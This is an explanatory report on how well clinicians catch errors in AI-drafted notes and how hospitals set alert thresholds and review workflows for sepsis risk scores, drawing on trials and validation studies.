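In a survey afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% found them trustworthy. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* also reports that 70% considered them accurate. These opinions have some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But a physician's confidence in the drafts is a poor guide to how many errors that physician catches.

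Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made the physicians less watchful. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this effect, called *vigilance decrement*, in which people may gradually pay less attention when a system rarely makes errors and miss the few that occur. The experiment could not test this explanation because every physician received the same proportion of faulty drafts. If it is right, clinicians may miss a larger share of errors when a scribe makes fewer of them. More than one in five drafts in the experiment were faulty, while physicians at Davis reported a serious error in about one draft in 19.

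### When the chatbot's diagnosis was wrong

Training seems an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that recruited only physicians who had already been trained. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

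Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

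Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| Result | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
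| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the scores on the cases with faulty advice fell by about twice as much as the table shows.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of bad information, not automation bias. This objection is hard to answer because both groups had the same chatbot, and only the quality of its advice differed. A physician who consulted a textbook containing the wrong answer would probably score lower too. To isolate automation bias, researchers could give physicians the same wrong advice from software and from a human colleague, and see which they followed more often. A third group with no advice would show how many physicians gave up a correct diagnosis they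 would have reached alone.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the wider literature, Sánchez (2026) similarly found that the evidence that AI impairs clinicians' performance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. These studies do not establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

The right remedy may depend on why physicians followed the wrong advice. If they defer too readily to software, prompting them to slow down might help, as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tried in a later trial. If they had no way of telling that the advice was wrong, they needed better information, such as a link from each line of a note to the words in the transcript. The earlier trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether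 the training helped.

Wrong advice doesn't always mislead physicians. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, fluent explanations of wrong answers reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

### Radiologists and misleading suggestions

Researchers studied this problem in radiology before ambient scribes became common. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

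Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

A later study of brain scans found that experience gave more protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false, such as a normal variation in a blood vessel marked as an aneurysm. On those scans, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. However, the nine readers were split into three groups, so the result for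 very experienced readers depends on very few people.

Experiments like these measure what happens when the AI is wrong, not whether it helps overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Reviewers may be easily misled by bad suggestions and still do better on average with the software.

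Radiology is only loosely comparable to AI scribing, because a radiologist who doubts the AI's suggestion can look at the image again, while a doctor can't repeat the visit to check a line in a draft note.

### Detection rates from other kinds of review

Fox and colleagues list several other measurements of human reviewers. In *CARE* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed summaries of medical documents. Another measurement tested 12 radiologists on single-word omissions that a reader could detect from the rest of the text. In a third, two physicians decided whether each of a set of clinical texts contained an error.

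| Reviewers | What they had to find | Result | Main difference from signing a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians | Planted errors in drafted messages | Caught 25–35% | They had not met the patients |
| Clinicians in *CARE* | Facts missing from a summary, with the source document alongside | Found 50.4% | Their task was to look for omissions |
| 12 radiologists | Missing words | Caught 42–92%, with an average of 61.8% | The surrounding text showed that something was missing |
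| Two physicians | Texts containing a wrong statement | Classified 69% and 81% of texts correctly | The score also gives credit for passing sound texts |

Fox and colleagues consider the 50.4% figure an optimistic upper bound. Clinicians in *CARE* highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and anyone who marks that much text will include many omissions. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day doesn't have time to highlight that much.

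The two physicians' scores look high mainly because they measure the share of all texts classified correctly, not the share of faulty texts caught. Suppose half the texts contain an error. A reviewer who catches 50% of the faulty texts and never flags a sound one would classify 75% of all the texts correctly. A vendor could truthfully call that reviewer "75% accurate" even though the reviewer missed half the errors.

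### What clinicians change in real drafts

Hospitals have far more data on edits than on errors caught, because software can automatically compare a draft with the signed note. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared the two in 62,811 note sections from outpatient clinics at University of California Health, which was piloting two commercial scribes.

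Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, inserted 165,939 new ones and reworded 52,542, or about 3.4 deletions, 2.6 insertions and 0.8 rewordings per section. The matching software treated two sentences as versions of each other only if they scored at least 75 for similarity, so a heavily rewritten sentence counts as one deletion and one insertion rather than a rewording.

The researchers looked mainly at *hedging*, words such as "likely" or "may" that express uncertainty. In the reworded text, 4,803 sections gained hedging where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all of theirs. The most common substitution replaced "likely" with "possibly". Rewording made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain.

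Some of these edits were probably corrections. The Fox audit found that scribes turn tentative statements into firm ones, so a doctor who changes "has pneumonia" to "likely has pneumonia" may be restoring what they said. But clinicians in earlier interviews said that phrases such as "low suspicion" offer medico-legal protection, so a doctor might also add doubt that nobody expressed during the visit. Zhou and colleagues couldn't separate the two motives because they compared drafts with final notes, not with recordings.

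An earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite found that clinicians edited drafts largely to improve clinical accuracy and add detail specific to their specialty. This finding doesn't show what share of errors clinicians caught, because editing data don't include the errors they missed.

Suppose two doctors each receive a draft with three errors. One rewrites a third of the note in her preferred style and happens to fix one error. The other fixes all three errors by changing three words. Their catch rates are 33% and 100%, but a dashboard that tracks the percentage of words changed would rank the first doctor as the more careful reviewer.

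Heavy editing can also mean that the drafts are bad. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics. The analysis found that AI drafts could sometimes add editing work. If a vendor's update makes its drafts worse, doctors will edit more and may still sign more errors than before.

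Light editing is just as ambiguous. In about 90% of the sections that Zhou and colleagues studied, clinicians didn't reword any hedging, although they may have added some in new sentences. The drafts may have expressed the right degree of certainty, or clinicians may have overlooked wording that was too certain or too tentative. The researchers also excluded 35,500 of the original 98,311 sections because the clinician's version was blank or the clinician's specialty was missing. Some sections may have been blank because the draft was so poor that the clinician deleted it.

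### The UCLA trial

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI scribes under ordinary working conditions at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to write notes with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with Nabla, or in their usual way. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

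In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds for physicians with Nabla, and from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds for the control group. Nabla therefore saved about 23 seconds per note beyond the control group's improvement, or just under eight minutes over 20 visits. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the saving at 9.5% relative to the control group. DAX produced no significant saving.

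Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so these averages probably mix notes with and without AI drafts. They also combine time spent writing with time spent reviewing. A physician could save 23 seconds by typing less or by reading less carefully, and the EHR's logs would show the same time either way. The trial doesn't support the assumption that a scribe frees up several minutes per visit that a hospital could reassign to checking.

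The physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. Missing information and wrong pronouns were the most common problems. These ratings reflect only errors that physicians noticed, so a physician who never checked the drafts could report no errors.

The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild. Based on the reported usage, physicians used a scribe in about 15,250 visits. If those drafts contained serious errors as often as the Davis drafts did, about 800 would have had one. Perhaps doctors fixed most of these errors before signing, or a pharmacist or patient noticed them later. Many may have been less dangerous than the Davis ratings suggested. Patients may also have been harmed without anyone connecting the harm to a note. The trial lasted two months and used physician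 surveys to assess safety, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How many serious errors remain after review

The number of notes that still have a serious error after review is the number of drafts, times the share with a serious error, times the share of those that the reviewer misses. At the 5.3% rate from Davis, 53 of 1,000 drafts would have a serious error. The last column below assumes a doctor who has 20 visits a day, five days a week, and so signs 1,000 notes in 10 weeks.

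| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Signed notes with a serious error, per 1,000 | For one doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nobody reads the drafts | 53 | About five a week |
| 25% | Worst result in the message study | 40 | Four a week |
| 35% | Best result in the message study | 34 | Three or four a week |
| 50% | Roughly the result in *CARE* | 26 or 27 | Two or three a week |
| 90% | Assumed | 5 | One every two weeks |

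The message study included only 20 physicians, so its catch rates are uncertain even for messages. The margins of error around the observed rates run from about 11% to 57%, which would leave between 47 and 23 faulty notes uncaught.

The starting figure of 53 per 1,000 is probably too low, because it counts only the errors that the Davis physicians noticed. If they noticed half the errors, the true number would be 106 per 1,000, and a 30% catch rate would leave 74 uncaught.

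Some evidence suggests that clinicians undercount errors in AI-written notes. In a scribe vendor's study of consultations in five countries, which Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor had deliberately made the automated reviewer more sensitive, so some of its extra findings may have been trivial or wrong. The study covers errors of every severity and doesn't show how many of the missed ones were serious.

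### Why neither catch rate transfers cleanly

Unlike the physicians in the message study, doctors signing their own notes remember the visit. That memory could raise the catch rate well above 35%, especially for errors in the plan. It would help less with a remark the doctor barely heard, or with a draft that arrives after the doctor has seen six more patients.

The planted errors in the message study also differed from most scribe errors. Two of them tested medical judgment, because the doctor had to recognize an emergency that the draft had missed. Catching most scribe errors instead requires noticing that the draft doesn't match what happened, and a doctor could be good at one task but poor at the other.

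Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually choose errors that are clearly wrong and important. A scribe's own errors are often based on something people really said, which makes them more believable. But natural errors can come in groups, and a doctor who spots one may become suspicious and read the rest more carefully.

Software can detect planted and natural errors at very different rates. Fox and colleagues built an automated checker and first tested it on notes from which they had removed a single fact. It flagged 24.6% of these notes and 2.7% of the intact ones. On notes written by commercial scribes, it flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which their audit had found no errors. Both rates were higher because the scribes' notes had more gaps. Human reviewers may respond differently, but a rate measured on planted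 errors doesn't reliably predict how many natural errors they will catch either.

Clinicians could catch a larger or smaller share of errors in practice than in the message study. The physicians in that study knew they were taking part in research, which may have made them more careful, but they also knew that no patient would receive their replies. Errors could also be easier to miss in a clinic, where serious ones are rarer than they were in the experiment and doctors may be running late.

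Even less evidence supports the 90% rate. In the studies that Fox and colleagues collected, only the best result among the 12 radiologists, 92%, exceeded it, and that was for detecting omitted words that were obvious from the surrounding text. Doctors with a short checklist, a fresh memory and enough time might reach 90% on drugs and doses, but nobody has shown that they do. A hospital that assumes 90% in its safety case should have to produce its own evidence.

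Doctors are probably more likely to miss plausible errors than obvious ones. They will usually fix a draft that gives the name of a chemotherapy drug as the patient's name, but they are more likely to sign one with a plausible wrong dose, which the next reader is also likely to believe. Counting all errors equally would therefore make review look more protective than it is.

For planning, the message study's range is a more cautious assumption than a 90% catch rate, though it may be too pessimistic for doctors who check their own notes promptly. Better drafts can reduce the remaining errors as effectively as better review. If doctors catch 30% of serious errors, halving the number in the drafts would leave about 19 faulty notes per 1,000 instead of 37. Doctors would have to catch 65% to get the same result through review alone.

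## Setting the alert threshold for a risk score

The alert threshold a hospital chooses for a risk score determines how much its staff have to review. A lower threshold flags more patients with sepsis, but nurses then have to examine many patients who are well.

### How well the second Epic model sorts patients

The largest test of the second Epic Sepsis Model covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. Wong and colleagues measured the model's *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model scored between 0.82 and 0.92.

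The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many alerts it will get. To estimate alert numbers, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at each site that flagged 60% of sepsis cases. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters | Cases flagged | False alerts | Reviews per true case |
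|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 41 | 25 | 163 | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 64 | 38 | 112 | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 58 | 4 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 18 | 11 | 39 | 5 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was much rarer there than at Oregon, so a smaller share of its alerts were correct (20% against 26%). A vendor that quotes only an AUROC leaves out this share, which determines the workload.

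### From a threshold to staff hours

At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of these (60%) and missed 16. It also wrongly flagged 17% of the other 959, which adds 163 false alerts. Staff would have to review 188 patients to find 25 with sepsis.

Review time depends on what the review involves, and measured times are hard to find. In *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring*, participants spent about 30 seconds on each alert, but they only looked at data from imaginary patients at home. A nurse who walks to the bedside, repeats the vital signs and calls a doctor needs far longer. At an assumed 10 minutes per review, 188 reviews take about 31 hours.

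Michigan had 32,642 encounters in the four months of the study, or about 272 a day. At that volume, the alerts would require 51 reviews a day to find about seven patients with sepsis. The reviews would take eight and a half hours a day at ten minutes each, or half that at five minutes each. These estimates assume that each patient sets off only one alert.

The 60% also excludes the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before the patient had a blood count and the model could give a usable score. If those cases are counted as missed, the model flagged about 42% of all cases.

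### What a higher threshold saves and misses

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, trained the second Epic model on local data, then ran it silently for nearly six months in 2024. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports how the model performed at different thresholds. The table converts the paper's rates to 10,000 encounters, which the group handles in a little over eight days, and again allows 10 minutes per review.

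| | Threshold of 9 | Threshold that flags 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patients to review | 2,120 | 880 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 242 | 176 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 52 | 118 |
| Staff hours | 353 | 147 |

The higher threshold avoids about 1,240 reviews but misses 66 more cases. At a threshold of 9, staff review 8.7 patients on average for each true case, but finding each of the 66 extra cases takes about 19 reviews, or more than three hours of staff time. A committee deciding whether to lower a threshold should look at the figure for the extra cases, because the average includes all the patients that the higher threshold would have flagged anyway.

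Whether three hours is too much depends partly on how useful the warning is. At a threshold of 9, the median warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Some of the 66 patients would have looked ill enough for a nurse to call a doctor without an alert, so the hospital may still catch cases that the model misses.

Dutta and colleagues chose a threshold of 9 using a statistical rule that balances sensitivity against false alarms. The rule doesn't account for how many nurses are on duty. No threshold would have made most alerts true, because the PPV never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

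The workload also depends on how sepsis is defined. The figures above use Sepsis-3, the definition on which the model was trained. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, compared with 1.2% under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting. A threshold of 9 flags 21.2% of encounters, so even if it caught every case under the quality-reporting definition, staff would review about 18 encounters for each case. Two hospitals can compare their alert burdens only after checking that they use the same definition.

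One threshold for the whole hospital may be a poor choice. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the model's AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and the scores are harder to tell apart. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the same balancing rule gave a threshold of 18. At that threshold, staff would review about five patients per true case, but the alert would fire for more than a third of those admissions.

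### Counting patients and counting alerts

All these figures count each patient once, as most studies of sepsis models do. A patient with sepsis counts as a success if the score crosses the threshold even once beforehand. But the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so a score that stays high for three hours exceeds the threshold 12 times. Nurses have to answer the repeated alerts, and counting each patient once leaves out much of that work.

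Wong and colleagues also counted every score separately, treating a high score as correct only if sepsis began within a set time.

| Sepsis must begin | Alerts to evaluate per true case |
|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 24 (Emory) to 69 (Michigan) |
| Within 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| At any time in the stay | 4 to 8 |

At 10 minutes each, 69 alerts would take eleven and a half hours. Counting per patient, Michigan needed about 80 minutes per true case.

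Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated a sepsis model per patient and per prediction on the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals run by Tufts Medicine. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient, with six false alerts for every true one, and 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

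Part of the difference comes from which score the per-patient method uses. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Clinicians can't select scores this way at the bedside because they don't know in advance who will develop sepsis or when. The method also excludes any false alerts that a patient with sepsis set off earlier in the stay.

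Longer stays also raise the chance of a false alert, because the patient is scored more times. Suppose each score has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold in a patient who is well. A patient with 11 scores, the median at MetroHealth, would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alert. A patient with 93, the median at Michigan, would have a 61% chance. The true gap is smaller because one patient's scores tend to rise and fall together. At Tufts, patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alert, since they stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

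The bias can also run in the opposite direction. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Judging each patient by their highest score and judging every score both gave an AUROC of about 0.67. When the researchers matched the two groups for how long they had been observed, the highest-score method looked better. A hospital therefore can't correct a per-patient figure by subtracting a fixed amount.

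Counting every score can make a model look worse than it is. At Michigan, the first correct alert came a median of 7.3 hours before sepsis, so a four-hour limit would treat many useful early warnings as false. The gap between per-encounter and per-prediction results also varies. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour limit. The 0.62 at Tufts may be lower than another hospital would find because Tufts had not tuned the model to its patients, and because Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay before averaging.

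Whether to count patients or alerts depends on what staff will do in response to an alert. Counting patients is reasonable if an alert adds the patient to a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but the hospital needs to count alerts if each one interrupts a nurse, who must then go to the bedside.

### Silencing repeat alerts

Many alerts are about patients someone has just checked. In *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, a study of a children's intensive care unit in Michigan, repeats made up 54% of sepsis alerts in one three-month period and 51% in another. The obvious remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. *P-WIN deployment* describes the use of a model that predicts critical deterioration in children, with repeat alerts silenced for 12 hours.

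Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours at their four sites. This cut the number of alerts substantially, but the PPV stayed low. Silencing spares nurses multiple alerts about the same patient, but it does not make the first alert more likely to be right.

Silencing further alerts after one fires can also hide an important one. At Tufts, an eight-hour silence reduced the per-prediction AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppress the alerts closer to its onset.

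Suppose a man arrives at 9 a.m. with a fast pulse, which sets off an alert. A nurse examines him, decides that pain is causing the fast pulse and moves on. At noon his blood pressure drops and his risk score doubles, but the software won't send another alert until 5 p.m.

The timing at Tufts made this more likely. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of scores crossed the threshold, compared with less than 3% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival. An eight-hour pause in alerts that starts soon after arrival therefore covers much of the period when sepsis usually begins. The AUROC may exaggerate the danger, because a nurse who answered the first alert may keep watching the patient.

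A safer rule might allow a second alert if the score rises by a large amount during the eight-hour silent period. *Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner Health in Louisiana sorted patients into four risk levels and interrupted staff only for the top two. A hospital could use the same levels and alert staff again when a patient moves from high to very high. Neither Wong's simulation nor the Tufts study tested such a rule, so a hospital should first run it without showing staff the alerts.

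### When the model repeats what doctors suspect

A model can perform well in an evaluation by relying on signs that doctors are already worried. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders enter the record and raise the patient's risk score, which can trigger an alert. If the patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis two hours later, the alert counts as an early warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before it fired.

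The first Epic sepsis model, released in 2018, could flag sepsis that clinicians were already treating, because it used antibiotic orders as an input. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh explains that its developers had also identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh's team tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, excluding scores that came after a clinician had acted. The team found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model sent alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

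A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital showed how much the timing mattered. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) gives the results:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

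Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, concludes that the model had learned "clinician suspicion, not physiology". The Michigan researchers, more cautiously, said they suspected that some of its data encoded doctors' suspicions. The practical result for a hospital is much the same either way, because a doctor has to review an alert that arrives after the blood culture order but learns very little from it.

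The second version does much better on this test. Wong and colleagues moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a culture, or a lactate blood test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 hours before the doctors' first order at Emory and 7.1 hours before at Michigan. At Oregon the median was 3.4 hours, but about a quarter of the correct alerts gave no lead time.

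Dutta and colleagues also found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they kept only scores from before the orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance held up before clinicians recognized sepsis, which seems slightly too strong given the lactate result.

Both studies still have a subtler circularity. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to records, they count a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated therefore counts as not having it, and an alert about that patient counts as false. These studies can show that the model sometimes detects sepsis before doctors do, but they can't show whether it finds cases that doctors miss altogether, which many hospitals hope it will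 do. To find out, clinicians would have to read the charts of flagged patients who never received treatment.

### Why a borrowed threshold may not work

Epic's own figures have been optimistic for other scores besides sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 independent studies with more than 2.3 million patients. Its search ended in August 2025, and its pooled sepsis result covers only the first version of the sepsis score.

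| Epic tool | Pooled AUROC | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Deterioration Index | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The averages combine widely different results from individual hospitals. In one study of nine hospitals, the first sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues add that hospitals with poor results may be less likely to publish them, so the true averages could be lower.

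The same threshold can also catch a different share of cases in different patient groups. At a threshold of 45, the End-of-Life Care Index flagged 63% of deaths among patients with metastatic cancer but only 23% among people aged 65 or older in the community. In one study of the Deterioration Index, which predicts intensive care transfer or death, raising the threshold from 41 to 54 increased the PPV from 6% to 14% but cut sensitivity from 50% to 24%. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently on their own patients before switching on its alerts, and to set the threshold for each use.

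Even a good local threshold can stop working. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model before and after COVID-19 arrived, with a fixed threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Within three weeks of the first cases, the number of patients in the hospitals had fallen by 35%, but daily alerts had risen by 43%. Hospitals had canceled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been as sound as the earlier ones, but nurses at Michigan complained that there were too many, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

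### Starting from the hours available

It is more realistic to set the threshold using both a target sensitivity and a limit on false alerts than to choose a sensitivity first and discover the workload later, as hospitals often do. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older emergency department model that was meant to find 80% of cases with no more than 15 false alerts a day. In 93,733 later visits, the model found 76.4% of cases and wrongly flagged 4.7% of patients without sepsis, or about 10 false alerts a day.

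A hospital can do the same with a model it has bought:

1. Decide how many hours a day staff can really spend on reviews, and divide by the time that one review takes. Time some actual reviews, because this figure matters as much as the model's accuracy.
2. Run the model silently, with the planned silencing rule in place, and find the lowest threshold that keeps alerts within that limit. Check the busiest shifts as well as the daily average.
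3. Count the sepsis cases that this threshold misses, including those with no usable score. Leave out alerts that came after the doctor's first order when counting successes.
4. If it misses too many, find more staff time, limit the alerts to units where the model works best, or leave them off.
5. Recount the alerts every month, and whenever the mix of patients or the model changes.

With Michigan's numbers, a team with four hours a day can do 24 ten-minute reviews. A threshold of 14 would send it 51 patients, even if each set off only one alert. The hospital could raise the threshold and accept a sensitivity below 60%, or roughly double the team's hours. If it does neither, the nurses will have to decide which 27 patients to skip, probably without knowing which alerts are true.

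## Choosing who reviews an alert and what they do next

A threshold determines how many alerts a hospital gets, but not whether anyone responds to them usefully. Hospitals have mainly tried sending alerts straight to the bedside clinician, to a remote reviewer who reads the chart first, or to a clinician who confirms or dismisses them in the record.

| Arrangement | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
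|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the bedside | COMPOSER, University of California San Diego | The reviewer can examine the patient at once | It interrupts people who already have patients to look after |
| Remote reviewer first | Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser Permanente | The reviewer has time to read the chart and can spare the ward weak alerts | The reviewer can't see the patient |
| Confirm or dismiss in the record | TREWS, Johns Hopkins | The hospital knows what the clinician decided | Someone can click an answer without examining the patient |

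### Straight to the bedside

Duke's early-warning system sent alerts to bedside nurses, who ignored most of them. Amusa and colleagues report that it sent 175,357 alerts at two hospitals within a year, or at least 240 per hospital per day. The rate of intensive care transfer or death did not measurably change. At another health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, which Mirugwe attributes to workload as well as the model.

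Nurses answered the alerts in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). The study's model, COMPOSER, predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours and runs in two emergency departments in San Diego. If a patient's score is above the threshold, a box appears when the nurse opens the chart. It lists the main reasons for the score, and the nurse can choose one of three responses: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or workup in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". The team chose nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and would see an alert only after opening that patient's chart.

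The departments averaged 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed about 6% of the alerts without answering and said they would notify a doctor for about 55%.

The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. In-hospital mortality was 9.5% after the launch, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) equals 22 fewer deaths than predicted. But mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated benefit assumes that mortality would otherwise have risen. This is plausible because the period included winter, but it can't be checked. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

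The effect also looks large for so few alerts. The departments had about 1,120 alerts in those five months. If one in five was right, as in earlier tests of the model, about 225 patients with sepsis had an alert, and the effect would mean that COMPOSER saved one in ten of them. Perhaps the alerts were more accurate in practice. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the launch may have made staff more watchful for sepsis, which would help patients who never had an alert.

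### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system that owns 21 hospitals, began with scores that ward staff could see. After a pilot at two hospitals it took the scores off front-line screens and put a team of remote nurses between the model and the wards, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) explain in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* The program, called the Advance Alert Monitor, works like this:

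1. Every hour, the model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying there or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. A risk of 8% or more sets off an alert.
2. A remote nurse reads the chart. If it supports the alert, the nurse contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, whose job is to assess patients who are getting worse.
3. The two nurses review the case together. The rapid-response nurse then assesses the patient and contacts the doctor.
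4. The doctor can start a rescue plan, which may include intensive care, or ask for an urgent consultation about palliative care, which focuses on comfort and on the patient's own goals. Some patients get both.
5. The remote nurse keeps watching the chart to make sure that all this happened.

Responding to alerts takes a lot of staff. According to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), each hospital needed 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses to fill one post around the clock. These nurses have no regular patients, and the program handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day, so they have time for each one. At the threshold in the previous section, Michigan's staff would have had 51 patients a day to review. Kaiser keeps its number of alerts low partly by accepting a sensitivity of 49%, so about half of the patients who deteriorate never set off an alert.

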